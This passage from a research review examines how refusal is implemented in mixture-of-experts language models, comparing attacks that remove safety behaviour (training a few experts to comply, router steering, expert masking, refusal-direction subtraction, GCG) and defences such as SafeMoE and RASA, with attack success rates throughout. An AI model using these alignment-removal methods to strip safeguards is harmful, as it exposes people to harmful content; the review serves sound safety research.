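| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.92 | 5.34 | 0.043 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.18 | 6.71 | 0.014 | 0.349 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.84 | 5.79 | 0.005 | 0.031 |

Routing was more similar between a refusal and a compliant answer to the same prompt than between refusals of two different prompts. This is a strong result because a refusal and a compliant answer use different words, but how strong depends on the measure. On Qwen3, the two comparisons differ 26-fold in divergence but by less than half an expert in overlap.

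The design also cannot detect routing differences at the point where a model normally starts to refuse. Both texts begin with the same prompt, and these models process each token using only the tokens before it, so the routing over the prompt is identical. If an expert that ran on the prompt's last few tokens triggered the refusal, attention could carry its signal into the answer, and this probe would not detect it.

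The second probe used harmless coding and translation tasks, with and without a prefix that induces a refusal. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless rewrites that kept the subject and sentence structure. A request for a plan to hack a government database, for example, became a request for a plan to protect it.

| Texts compared | Divergence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task with and without the refusal prefix | 0.010 | 7.04 |
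| Translation task with and without the refusal prefix | 0.035 | 7.68 |
| Coding and translation tasks, both with the prefix | 0.338 | 2.93 |
| Harmful prompt and its harmless rewrite | 0.101 | not reported |
| Two different harmful prompts | 0.236 | not reported |
| Two different harmless rewrites | 0.228 | not reported |

Changing the task altered the routing about 10 to 34 times as much as adding the prefix, but this ratio probably overstates the effect of topic. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, who report the same probes, say the translation tasks came from a Cherokee–English collection. Cherokee sentences differ from descriptions of Python functions in vocabulary and grammar as well as subject, whereas the comparison with and without the prefix covers exactly the same words.

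The third probe is the most direct test of whether harmful intent affects routing, and its result is more mixed. Removing the harmful intent changed the routing less than half as much as swapping one prompt for another, but three to ten times as much as adding the refusal prefix. Some of that change may come from the replaced words rather than the change in intent.

### Changing a few experts with the router frozen

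If routing follows topic and refusal happens inside the experts, changing the experts that a harmful request reaches should be enough to remove refusal. Zhang and colleagues selected a few routed experts in each of five models, favouring those that harmful prompts activated more than ordinary prompts did, and trained them to comply with harmful requests. They froze the router and all other parts, so the training changed between 0.12 and 0.95 per cent of the parameters.

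They counted successes at three levels. A reply passes the raw level if a classifier judges it harmful. To pass the valid level, it must also pass automatic checks for garbled or repetitive text. The strict level also requires GPT-4o to rate the reply at least 4 out of 5 for staying on topic and being specific.

| Method | What it changes | Raw ASR | Valid ASR | Strict ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
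| RASET | Weights inside a few experts | 78.6% | 74.0% | 50.5% |
| SteerMoE | Which experts the router favours or skips | 47.1% | 26.6% | 12.9% |
| SAFEx masking | Which experts the router can pick | 28.9% | 12.4% | 6.6% |
| GCG | Text added to the prompt | 12.5% | 3.8% | 0.8% |

With no attack, the raw attack success rate was 3.1 per cent. RASET's strict success rate ranged from 29.5 per cent on Phi-3.5-MoE to 71.5 per cent on Qwen3.

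To check these levels, three of the researchers labelled 150 replies by hand. The strict level matched their majority verdict on 94.7 per cent of replies. The valid level matched on 76.7 per cent, mainly because it counted as successes 34 replies that the labellers rejected. The check was not independent, but it suggests that looser counts substantially overstate how often an attack produces usable harmful content.

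### The cost of router steering

About 64 per cent of RASET's raw successes also passed the strict level, compared with 27 per cent of SteerMoE's. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to misrouting. If experts specialise by subject, forcing tokens away from their usual experts sends them to experts poorly suited to the request. The model may stop refusing, but its answer is vague, off-topic or incoherent.

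Tests of general ability support this account better for SAFEx masking than for SteerMoE. On 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, average accuracy fell from 69.9 per cent to 45.4 per cent under SAFEx masking, 59.0 per cent under SteerMoE and 62.4 per cent after RASET's training. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, SteerMoE scored 63.0 per cent and RASET 63.4 per cent. These small differences between SteerMoE and RASET do not explain why RASET's strict ASR was nearly four times SteerMoE's.

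Training is another likely reason, since RASET trains experts to comply while preserving the model's ordinary abilities, whereas SteerMoE does no training. Without the part of the training that preserves those abilities, RASET's raw ASR on DeepSeek-V2-Lite was still 84.5 per cent, but its strict ASR fell from 61.5 to 24.5 per cent. The router was frozen in both cases. GCG, which does not modify the router, lost a larger share of its successes at the strict level than SteerMoE did. Poor answers can therefore have causes other than misrouting.

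Lighter steering can also leave the answers coherent. In *MASCing*, te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues (2026) shifted router scores only while the model processed the prompt, not while it wrote the answer. In four models, this raised the share of adult-content requests that the models fulfilled from 52.6 to 82.0 per cent, counting only coherent answers with the requested content. They also used the method to defend against jailbreaks that spread a harmful request over several messages. The share of these conversations that seven models withstood rose from 52.5 to 83.9 per cent, while refusals of harmless prompts rose by 3.3 percentage points. Routing therefore has more influence on refusal than a purely topic-based account would suggest.

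### Support for the location claim

RASET's success is evidence against a separate route for refusal, but it also supports one part of the rival view, that safety depends on a few experts. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, training the experts RASET selected gave a strict attack success rate of 61.5 per cent, compared with 8.2 per cent for the same number of randomly chosen experts.

Training random experts is a weak control because a random expert rarely runs on a harmful prompt, so training it is unlikely to change the answer. A fairer control would train experts that run on harmful prompts as often as the selected experts do, but run equally often on harmless ones.

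The selected experts might also specialise in subjects such as weapons or hacking, because the harmful and ordinary prompts came from different collections. Te Lintelo and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on routing data from two such collections can tell them apart by topic alone. This possibility fits the topic view, but it means the selection method does not identify experts dedicated to safety.

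The earlier caution about inferring location from disabling parts of a model also applies to editing them. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reports that equally optimised edits to 16 attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, worked equally well whether the heads were chosen for their link to truthfulness or at random. Training a few experts could similarly create a new tendency to comply that overrides a refusal signal from elsewhere.

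Freezing the router did not fully preserve the routing either, because the altered experts changed the vectors that later routers received. After training, the top eight experts for harmful prompts included an average of 5.66 from the top eight before training, compared with about 7 for coding and translation. In the first probe, refusals of two different harmful prompts shared between 5.34 and 6.71 experts. Judged by overlap, training therefore changed a harmful prompt's routing about as much as replacing it with another harmful prompt would, although the first probe measured answers and this test measured prompts. Measured by divergence, the shift was more modest, at 0.081. Zhang and colleagues consider both shifts comparable to the routing's normal variation, but "largely preserved" is a generous description given the overlap figure.

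### Small differences that averages can hide

Different experts can run even when the divergence is low. In the earlier four-expert example, raising one logit from 0.5 to 1.1 replaced one of the two experts that ran. The divergence between the probabilities before and after this change is about 0.009, slightly less than the smallest value in the second and third probes.

The overlap measure can also miss important differences because it adds up weights over a whole text, so an expert that matters on a single token may never reach the top eight. Even a high overlap leaves room for decisive changes. On Qwen3, refusal and compliance shared an average of 7.18 of the top eight experts per layer, which means their lists differed in about 39 places across 48 layers. Masking only 12 experts with SAFEx lowered the same model's refusal rate by 22 percentage points.

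Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, found a possible case of this in Mixtral. The model used its experts in broadly similar ways on ten harmful and ten harmless prompts. Yet suppressing five of its 256 experts, which had been more active on the harmless prompts, cut refusals and other non-compliant replies to 100 harmful prompts from 24 to 14. Suppressing five experts chosen by a different method cut them from 34 to 22. The result is only suggestive, because the two counts before suppression differ by 10, about as much as each reduction.

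The second and third probes are also limited because they measure routing only on the prompt. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) found in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that routing on the prompt is a poor guide to routing in the answer. In the later layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an exam question and an article about Wimbledon used nearly the same experts until the model began to answer the question. Keeping only the 12 most-used experts in each of the last two layers barely affected the model's predictions of prompt text but made its predictions of answers much worse. A harmful prompt and its harmless rewrite could likewise use the same experts until the model begins to refuse.

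### What "topic" means

The probes support the claim that routing depends more on a request's content and wording than on whether the model refuses, but they do not show that experts correspond to human subject categories. Wang and colleagues argue that a router simply sends similar vectors to similar experts, and that similarity inside a model need not match those categories. They ran solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems through three MoE models. Solutions to the same problem by different models shared only about 60 per cent of their most-used experts, roughly the same share as one model's solutions to different problems.

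Other work also suggests that routing follows categories that are narrower or more mixed than topics. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) concludes that experts in the deep layers of OLMoE specialise mainly in small tasks, such as producing particular kinds of token. *RouterInterp* (2026) reports that no single concept explains when an expert runs, but that a combination of features can. Refusal could be one of those features without dominating the average. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues accept that their probes "do not exclude behavior-associated experts".

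### The consequence for defences

If refusal happens inside the experts, keeping harmful requests on their original route will not protect a model whose experts have changed. Zhang and colleagues tested this with SafeMoE, a defence that penalises changes in routing during fine-tuning. Across three models, it lowered the RASET attack's average strict attack success rate from 61.2 to 46.2 per cent. The harmful requests still reached the altered experts, so a defence would also have to protect the weights inside them.

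## The view that refusal is spread across the network, much of it outside the experts

Some researchers think much of refusal comes from outside the experts. In their account, attention and many successive layers each add to a signal in the residual stream, and the experts supply only part of it. Under the two previous views, refusal occurs in the experts, either in a few that the router must select or in whichever ones handle the topic.

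### The refusal direction

The main tool for testing this view comes from work on dense models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 chat models of up to 72 billion parameters on harmful and harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the end of each prompt. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages. If $h'(p)$ is the vector that leaves a given layer at a given token position when the model reads prompt *p*, then

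$$v = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h'(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h'(p)$$

Averaging cancels much of the variation between prompts, such as subject and wording, and leaves the difference between the harmful and harmless sets. Each layer and token position gives its own *v*. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that controlled refusal best while disturbing other behaviour least.

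Adding *v* to the residual stream made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests.

Erasing is different from subtracting. If $\hat v$ is *v* scaled to length one, the two operations are

$$\text{subtracting: } h' \to h' - v \qquad\qquad \text{erasing: } h' \to h' - (h' \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

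Subtracting shifts every vector by the same amount. Erasing removes however much of the direction a vector contains, so that none is left.

Many parts of a network can write along the same direction, so refusal can depend on a single direction without being confined to one place. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found this in OLMo-3-7B, a dense model. Removing one direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 57.5 per cent to none, but dozens of attention heads had helped to write that direction. The ten most important heads accounted for 45 per cent of the heads' combined contribution, and it took 67 to reach 80 per cent.

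### Taking a layer apart

Marbut and colleagues used the refusal direction to ask how much of the signal comes from the experts. The residual stream is a sum, so the difference of means is a sum too. If *h* is the vector entering a layer, *a* is what attention adds and *y* is what the experts add, then

$$h' = h + a + y \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = v_h + v_a + v_y$$

where each term on the right is the difference of means for that component alone. Subtracting *v* acts on the whole signal. A direction computed only from expert outputs captures what the experts in that layer contribute, and leaves out attention and everything that earlier layers have written.

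They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral and OLMoE on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. They also varied the system prompt, the instructions an operator places before every user's message. Each model ran with no system prompt, with a brief instruction to refuse harmful requests, and with a longer one containing general safety guidance.

Subtracting the whole-layer direction gave attack success rates of 66 to 94 per cent. Subtracting a single expert's direction achieved, on average, 78 per cent of the whole-layer rate when the expert could come from any layer, and 54 per cent when the layer and token position had to match those of the whole-layer direction. Using all the experts that the router picked gave similar averages of 78 and 61 per cent, respectively.

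The table converts the single-expert results from shares of the whole-layer rate into ordinary attack success rates.

| Model | System prompt | No steering | Whole layer | One expert, any location | One expert, same location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 10% | 94% | 73% | 65% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Brief | 0% | 66% | 74% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Longer | 0% | 83% | 28% | 13% |
| Mixtral | None | 46% | 92% | 88% | 45% |
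| Mixtral | Brief | 8% | 77% | 21% | 7% |
| Mixtral | Longer | 6% | 77% | 72% | 1% |
| OLMoE | None | 64% | 90% | 91% | 87% |
| OLMoE | Brief | 35% | 94% | 79% | 94% |
| OLMoE | Longer | 52% | 93% | 75% | 88% |

The three models behave very differently. In OLMoE, intervening on one expert in the right layer has almost the same effect as intervening on the whole layer. In Mixtral, intervening on one expert in the right layer has almost no effect. With no system prompt, the model answered 45 per cent of the requests with the intervention and 46 per cent without it.

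Marbut and colleagues nevertheless count the Mixtral result as a recovery of 49 per cent, because their measure includes requests the model would have answered anyway. If only the increase over each model's normal rate is counted, the average recovery for one expert is about 73 per cent at a free location and 45 per cent at the fixed one. The gap is therefore slightly larger than in the published figures.

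### Why the gap points outside the experts

At the fixed location, the whole-layer and expert-level interventions act on the same layer, but only the whole-layer direction includes $v_h$ and $v_a$. If the whole-layer direction suppresses refusal much better, attention or earlier layers probably carry a good part of the signal.

Some or all of the missing part may still come from experts in earlier layers. $v_h$ includes everything those experts have added, so a signal that an expert added three layers earlier counts as bypassing the experts in the current layer. The gap shows only that the experts in one layer are not enough.

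The gap also combines refusals with non-responses, such as incoherent text. When GPT-OSS-20B was steered with one expert at the fixed location, it refused only 3 per cent of requests, averaged over the three system prompts, and gave non-responses to another 59 per cent. Most of the gap in that model therefore comes from damaged output and is little evidence of whether refusal survived elsewhere.

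Mixtral provides better evidence. It still refused 68 per cent of the requests when all the selected experts were steered at the fixed location, and it produced no non-responses. Its refusals evidently depended on something outside the experts in that layer.

The high recovery at free locations is also limited evidence, partly because a wider search is more likely to find a direction that works. To measure experts that rarely run, the experiment also made every expert process every token. Each expert received a vector that might already carry a signal of harm from attention or earlier layers. An expert that only passed this signal on would still yield a useful direction, so a 78 per cent recovery does not show that a single expert produces most of the refusal.

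### System prompts and the role of attention

Safety-related system prompts made expert-level steering at the fixed location less effective. Marbut and colleagues report that average recovery fell from 76 per cent without a system prompt to 46 per cent with one, although the figures in their results table average about 49 per cent. They suggest that the model has two routes to refusal, with the feed-forward experts holding the refusal behaviour learned in training and attention bringing in instructions from the system prompt.

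This view must be partly right, because the instructions in a system prompt can reach later tokens only through attention. But attention could carry the instructions to the experts, which could then produce the refusal. Marbut and colleagues did not measure attention's contribution separately, and they say a direct test of their explanation would have to.

Measured as an increase over each model's normal rate, recovery falls only from about 56 to 42 per cent. GPT-OSS-20B accounts for most of the drop, going from 75 to 48 per cent, while OLMoE hardly changes.

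More direct evidence about attention comes from dense models. Reblitz-Richardson traced which components write the refusal signal at the token just before the answer begins. Feed-forward networks supplied 38 per cent of it in OLMo-3-7B and 30 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, which leaves attention with the larger share in both. If an MoE model had a similar split, most of the signal would come from outside the experts. The split may differ, though, because the experts hold most of an MoE model's parameters.

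### Doubts about safety experts

Marbut and colleagues also question whether routing can identify the experts that matter for safety. They counted how often each expert was the router's first choice on harmful and on harmless prompts. In GPT-OSS-20B, most experts showed no difference and a few showed a large one, which at first sight suggests that a small group handles safety.

But GPT-OSS-20B runs four experts per layer for each token, and its router favours those four only slightly over the rest. Together they hold about 15 per cent of the routing probability on average, compared with 12.5 per cent if it were spread evenly across all 32 experts. The first choice gets only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, so counting first choices ignores three experts that contribute almost as much.

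When the researchers counted all four, the differences between harmful and harmless prompts were spread over more experts, and entropy, their measure of spread, rose by 38 per cent. They conclude that the apparent concentration "largely disappears". That is rather strong, given that the entropy was still about 2.0, compared with about 3.2 in Mixtral, which has a third as many experts. The choice of experts also still matters when their probabilities are nearly equal, because only four of the 32 experts run.

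Their other evidence counts more strongly against the idea of safety experts. Across the nine combinations of model and system prompt, the correlation between an expert's routing difference and its direction's effect on refusal ranged from −0.35 to 0.32. In seven of the nine, the expert whose direction most resembled that of the whole layer had too small a routing difference to qualify as a safety expert. A comparison with randomly chosen experts gave a similar result in Mixtral and OLMoE, but not in GPT-OSS-20B.

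### Conflicting results on GPT-OSS-20B

Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, report further evidence that refusal is spread out, from a much larger MoE model with 320 billion parameters. In their experiments, editing attention, the dense parts or the routed experts alone removed little refusal, but editing all three removed most of it, as one would expect if each part can largely make up for the loss of another. The routed experts therefore contribute to refusal, but they are far from the whole mechanism.

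The evidence on GPT-OSS-20B is harder to reconcile. Marbut and colleagues got it to answer 66 to 94 per cent of harmful requests by subtracting one direction, but Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction whose removal coherently stopped it refusing. GPT-OSS-20B writes out a chain of thought before its answer, so a refusal direction can be taken from the prompt or from the reasoning. In Reblitz-Richardson's tests, erasing a direction taken from the end of the prompt turned 4 per cent of refusals into coherent compliance, and erasing one taken from the last token of the reasoning turned none. Erasing a third direction, averaged over the reasoning, removed 88 per cent of refusals, but only by making the text incoherent.

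A third result falls between these two. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, also erased a refusal direction while letting the model reason. Compliance with harmful requests rose in all four models they tested, including GPT-OSS-20B. The method worked less reliably than on models that do not reason, and scores on ordinary reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30 per cent of their original value.

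| Study | Operation | Reasoning | Result on GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marbut and colleagues | Subtracting | Skipped | 66 to 94% of harmful requests answered |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Erasing | Left on | More compliance, with some loss of ability |
| Reblitz-Richardson | Erasing | Left on | At most 4% of refusals coherently reversed |

The choice between subtracting along the direction and erasing it could explain some of the conflict. Suppose that harmful prompts have an average component of 2 along the direction, that harmless ones have −3, and that the model refuses whenever the component is above −1. Subtracting 5, the difference between the averages, moves a typical harmful prompt to −3, and the model complies. Erasing the component sets it to 0, which is still above −1, so the model refuses.

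In Reblitz-Richardson's results on OLMo-3-7B, the effect of removing the refusal direction depended on how it was removed. Changing the weights to remove it eliminated refusals, but erasing it from the running vectors after one layer raised the refusal rate from 62 to 78 per cent.

Reasoning is another likely cause. Marbut and colleagues made GPT-OSS-20B skip its chain of thought, because their method scores a direction by its effect on the first word of the answer. Whether the model refuses normally depends largely on its reasoning. When Yamaguchi and colleagues generated several answers from the same chain of thought, the answers almost always agreed on whether to refuse. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted arguments into the model's reasoning, it refused all seven harmless requests and complied with six of ten harmful ones. A model that reasons has many tokens in which to return to refusing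 after an intervention, so the 66 to 94 per cent may not apply to the model as people normally use it.

The studies also used different test requests, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap on its own. Reblitz-Richardson used a deliberately varied set that was not used to estimate the direction, and a direction that works on some kinds of harm may fail on others. However, Marbut and colleagues also tested on requests from a separate collection.

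The coherence filter explains even less. Reblitz-Richardson used it to reject the direction that had an 88 per cent removal rate, but Marbut and colleagues also excluded incoherent answers from their successes, and only 10 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's replies under whole-layer steering were non-responses. A stricter filter might lower their success rate somewhat, but could hardly bring it close to 4 per cent.

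None of these differences fully resolves the conflict, since Yamaguchi and colleagues erased a direction with reasoning left on and still saw an effect. The two groups that added or subtracted directions in MoE models also disagree about routing. Marbut and colleagues conclude that routing does not hinder steering, but Zhang and colleagues found that steering worked poorly in Mixtral because it disturbed the routing. They also found that steering with a difference-of-means direction did not change GPT-OSS-20B's rate of harmful answers.

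### Detection and response

Researchers who locate safety in particular experts can answer the doubts about routing by arguing that recognising a harmful request and refusing it may be separate jobs done by different experts, as Lai and colleagues proposed with their detection and control groups. An expert that helps recognise harm would run more often on harmful prompts, but steering with its output might have little effect on refusal. Marbut and colleagues accept that their routing measure may have found mostly experts of this kind.

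This is plausible because they counted routing only over the last few tokens of each prompt, so they could have missed experts that become active once the model starts to write a refusal. Reblitz-Richardson also found that GPT-OSS-20B represents harmfulness and refusal separately. The direction for harmfulness was nearly at right angles to a later direction for refusal, with a cosine of 0.16 (0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction). This supports treating harmfulness and refusal as two signals, but it does not show that different experts produce them.

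The reply explains why routing statistics could be a poor guide to steering even if safety experts exist, but not why Mixtral kept refusing when the researchers steered every expert the router picked in the chosen layer, since this included any response experts running there. The location claim could still be true only if the important experts were in other layers, and several layers would then have to contribute.

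If refusal is spread across the network, a defence that protects only selected experts leaves attention and the rest of the network open to change. Spreading refusal over more components would not necessarily make it safer, because when many components write along one direction, an attacker can target the direction instead. In all three of Marbut and colleagues' models, subtracting that direction at a single layer was enough to get answers to most harmful requests.

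## Whether current methods find the experts that matter

The evidence for all three views rests partly on rankings of experts, which researchers use to choose which experts to mask, steer or retrain. The rankings use scores that measure different things, and an expert near the top of one ranking can be near the bottom of another. If an experiment fails, it may be because safety does not depend on a few experts, or only because the score picked the wrong ones.

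### Scores based on use

The simplest score compares how often an expert runs on harmful and on harmless prompts. If $f_e(D)$ is the share of tokens in a set of texts *D* for which the router picks expert *e*, then

$$F_e = f_e(D_{\text{harmful}}) - f_e(D_{\text{harmless}})$$

An expert that runs on 30 per cent of the tokens in harmful prompts and 10 per cent of those in harmless ones scores 0.20, the difference between the two rates. Marbut and colleagues counted only the expert the router ranked first, while Siddiky and colleagues counted every expert it selected. Fayyaz and colleagues applied the same subtraction to replies, comparing refusals with harmful answers to the same prompt. When the two sets contain different prompts, the score can also reflect differences in subject or wording.

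Zhang and colleagues used a weighted contrast to choose the experts that RASET trains. It adds up routing weights instead of counting selections. If $A_e(D)$ is the average weight that expert *e* receives, then

$$S_e = A_e(D_{\text{harmful}}) - \lambda\,A_e(D_{\text{ordinary}})$$

The constant λ sets how much the score subtracts for an expert's ordinary use. At λ = 0 the score measures only use on harmful prompts, and at λ = 1 it is the difference between harmful and ordinary use. In between, an expert with the same average weight *a* on both sets still scores (1 − λ)*a*, so a heavily used general-purpose expert can rank high. The subtraction seems to matter little, since RASET's strict attack success rate on DeepSeek-V2-Lite stayed between 58.5 and 61.5 per cent for every value of λ tested from 0 to 1.

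Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, compared jailbreaks that worked with plain requests that the model refused. Their method, RASA, retrains the experts with the highest values of

$$\Delta_e = P(e \text{ runs} \mid \text{successful jailbreak}) - P(e \text{ runs} \mid \text{refused plain request})$$

Each jailbreak has the same harmful aim and much the same subject as the plain request it is paired with, but the wording differs. The jailbreaks garble the text, wrap the request in a story or add persuasion, so a high score may show that an expert responds to an unusual style of writing.

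### Two meanings of "safety-critical expert"

The phrase "safety-critical expert" means nearly opposite things in different papers. *SAFEx* identifies the experts that control refusal as those that run often on plain harmful requests but drop out of the top ranks under a jailbreak. *RASA* uses the phrase for experts that run more when a jailbreak succeeds.

Suppose an expert runs on 30 per cent of refused requests and 10 per cent of successful jailbreaks. Under the *SAFEx* definition it is a candidate for the control group, and masking it should make the model refuse less. Its RASA score is −0.20, so RASA would leave it alone. If the two percentages were swapped, RASA would treat the expert as a weak point and retrain it to refuse. RASET instead applies "safety-critical" to experts that run more often on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones, whether or not the model refuses. Advice to "protect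 the safety-critical experts" could therefore mean either leaving certain experts unchanged or changing them.

*SAFEx* and RASA also combine their samples in opposite ways. *SAFEx* keeps only the experts that rank near the top in every sample. RASA chooses experts again for each batch of training prompts, so over a whole run it retrains every expert that ranked high in any batch. On OLMoE, it retrained 234 to 265 experts, depending on the jailbreak, and 86 to 96 per cent of them were in the first four layers. Those layers contain 256 experts in total, so for each jailbreak RASA retrained roughly four-fifths of them or more.

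When Liang and colleagues averaged the scores over all batches before ranking, the top 128 experts were spread almost evenly across OLMoE's 16 layers. They attribute this to early-layer experts scoring very high in some batches and low in others. The apparent location of the safety-critical experts therefore depends on whether scores are averaged before ranking. Fayyaz and colleagues, using a different score, identified experts mainly in the middle layers.

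### Use and influence

How often an expert runs does not necessarily show how much it affects refusals. In a hypothetical example, a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, and a researcher switches off one of two experts at a time.

| Invented expert | Runs on harmful prompts | Runs on harmless prompts | Frequency difference | Refusals without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% of tokens | 20% of tokens | 0.20 | 89 |
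| B | 2% of tokens | 1% of tokens | 0.01 | 60 |

Expert A might process commands, which are common in harmful requests, and have a near-duplicate that takes over when A is switched off. Expert B might run only on the last token before the answer and supply much of the signal to refuse. Ranking experts by how often they run would put A far ahead of B. A researcher who followed that ranking would switch off A, see almost no change, and wrongly conclude that refusal does not depend on any single expert.

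### Router-gradient sensitivity

Siddiky and colleagues tried to measure influence directly. Let *L*(*p*) be the model's average loss when it predicts each token of prompt *p* from the tokens before it, and let $w_e$ be the router's row of *d* weights for expert *e*. The score is the average size of the gradient:

$$G_e(p) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left|\frac{\partial L(p)}{\partial w_{e,j}}\right|$$

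An expert's score is high when a tiny change in the router's weights for that expert would noticeably change the model's predictions. The researchers averaged each expert's score separately over malicious and benign prompts, then ranked the experts by the malicious average minus the benign average.

A short derivation shows why this ranking can differ from one based on frequency. In a layer that renormalises the weights of the chosen experts, the effect of a chosen expert's logit on the layer's output *y* is

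$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial r_e} = g_e\,\bigl(E_e(x) - y\bigr)$$

The effect is large if the expert has a substantial weight and its output differs from the mixture. A frequently used expert has little effect if its output is close to that of the experts that run with it, so expert A in the example could score low. The score still depends on use, because in such a layer an expert has no gradient on tokens for which it does not run.

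The score may not find the experts important for refusal, for two reasons. First, it measures how well the model predicts the prompt, and Siddiky and colleagues say that it is not a direct "safety gradient". Second, a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, whereas switching off an expert removes its whole output and brings in a substitute.

### A comparison on five models

Siddiky and colleagues tested whether the score works anyway. They ranked the experts in five models by frequency difference and by gradient, using 500 benign and 500 malicious prompts. They then suppressed the top-ranked experts and counted refusals on 100 other malicious prompts. They tried five sizes of expert set for each model, which gave 25 comparisons.

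They controlled for three other explanations:

- **Expert count.** Each method suppressed the same number of experts.
- **Traffic.** In a separate comparison, each method suppressed experts that together received about the same share of the routing on malicious prompts, from 1 to 5 per cent. This makes the random control fairer, since a few randomly chosen experts might hardly ever run.
- **Depth.** The gradient ranking favoured later layers, with 56 per cent of its experts in the deepest third of the model, compared with 29 per cent for frequency. The researchers therefore also picked the experts with the highest frequency difference within each layer, taking as many from each layer as the gradient ranking had.

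The gradient ranking reduced refusals more than the frequency ranking in 24 of the 25 comparisons, both when expert counts were equal and when traffic was similar. When depth was matched, it reduced them more in 23 comparisons and tied in two. It also reduced refusals more than the average of ten random sets in all 25 comparisons, both with equal counts and with similar traffic.

The table gives each method's lowest number of refusals at any set size. The last column compares the ten experts used most on malicious prompts with the ten used most on benign ones.

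| Model | Refusals with nothing suppressed | Lowest with gradient ranking | Lowest with frequency ranking, depth matched | Top-ten experts in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 58 | 49 | 54 | 4 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 94 | 82 | 92 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 82 | 59 | 76 | 6 |
| OLMoE | 34 | 9 | 40 | 6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 94 | 74 | 93 | 7 |

The difference is clearest in OLMoE. Suppressing experts chosen by the gradient ranking cut its refusals from 34 to 9, while suppressing experts chosen by frequency raised them at every set size, to as many as 44 in the depth-matched test. Raw frequency is a poor guide partly because many of the experts used most on malicious prompts are used just as much on benign ones, as the overlap in the last column shows.

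The effect was modest in most of the models. The four other than OLMoE still refused 49 to 82 of the 100 prompts at their lowest. OLMoE's 74 per cent fall in refusals is less exceptional than it looks, because the model refused so few prompts to begin with. Its refusal rate fell by 25 percentage points, compared with 23 for DeepSeek-MoE and 20 for Qwen3. These effects are still large relative to the number of experts suppressed, which was only about 1 to 2 per cent of the routed experts.

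The 25 comparisons are weaker evidence than 25 independent ones would be, because they reuse five models, the same 100 prompts and overlapping sets of experts. If each model is counted once, the gradient ranking did better five times out of five, which would happen by chance about once in 32 tries if the two rankings were equally good. Suppressing more experts did not always reduce refusals further. Mixtral's refusals fell to 49 but returned to 56 with the largest set.

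No comparison matched count, traffic and depth at once. The malicious prompts used for ranking came from AdvBench and the benign ones from AEGIS2.0, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts, so both rankings may partly reflect differences in style between the two collections. But the 100 test prompts came from AEGIS2.0, so the gradient ranking did carry over to harmful requests from a different collection than the malicious prompts used to produce it.

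The sign of the frequency difference may be unreliable too. In Siddiky's separate study of Mixtral, suppressing five experts that were more active on *harmless* prompts removed 10 of 24 non-compliant replies. In the five-model study, suppressing experts that were more active on malicious prompts never removed more than 4 of Mixtral's 58 refusals in the depth-matched test. The two studies had very different starting points, so this is only weak evidence against the assumption that the experts used more on harmful prompts produce refusals.

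### Tests against random experts

Marbut and colleagues also tested whether frequency is a better guide than chance, using a different intervention. They subtracted one expert's refusal direction at a time and left the expert running. They compared experts that had large routing differences between harmful and harmless prompts with a random selection from the rest. The table gives the average attack success rate for each group, with the routing-selected group first.

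| Model | No system prompt | Brief system prompt | Longer system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32% / 12% | 20% / 10% | 19% / 13% |
| Mixtral | 25% / 23% | 4% / 21% | 6% / 13% |
| OLMoE | 27% / 28% | 33% / 27% | 41% / 41% |

The routing-selected experts did significantly better than the random ones only in GPT-OSS-20B. In Mixtral with a system prompt, the random experts did better. The GPT-OSS result is a little surprising, because counting only the router's first choice leaves out three experts with nearly equal weight in that model. Each rate came from short replies to 25 prompts. Six of the nine settings showed no statistically significant advantage, so the test gives little evidence that routing differences reliably identify the experts that drive refusal.

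When Liang and colleagues retrained random experts instead of those RASA selected, the models still became highly resistant to the jailbreak used in training, but over-refusal was 22 to 72 percentage points higher than with RASA's selection. Resistance to one jailbreak therefore does not show that a method found the right experts, though the lower over-refusal with RASA suggests that its ranking is useful.

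### Which ranking works depends on the intervention

Zhang and colleagues also compared frequency with gradients, and got the opposite result from Siddiky and colleagues. They used each of four scores to choose the same number of experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, then trained those experts to comply with harmful requests.

| How the experts were chosen | Strict ASR after training |
|---|---|
| Weighted contrast between harmful and ordinary prompts | 61.5% |
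| Use on harmful prompts alone | 58.5% |
| Gradient of the refusal loss | 43.0% |
| Effect of removing the expert on the refusal loss | 20.5% |

The refusal loss measures how poorly the model predicts the text of a refusal. Both scores based on it are more closely tied to refusal than the one Siddiky and colleagues used, but both did worse than frequency. The most direct measure, which records the change when each expert is removed, came last.

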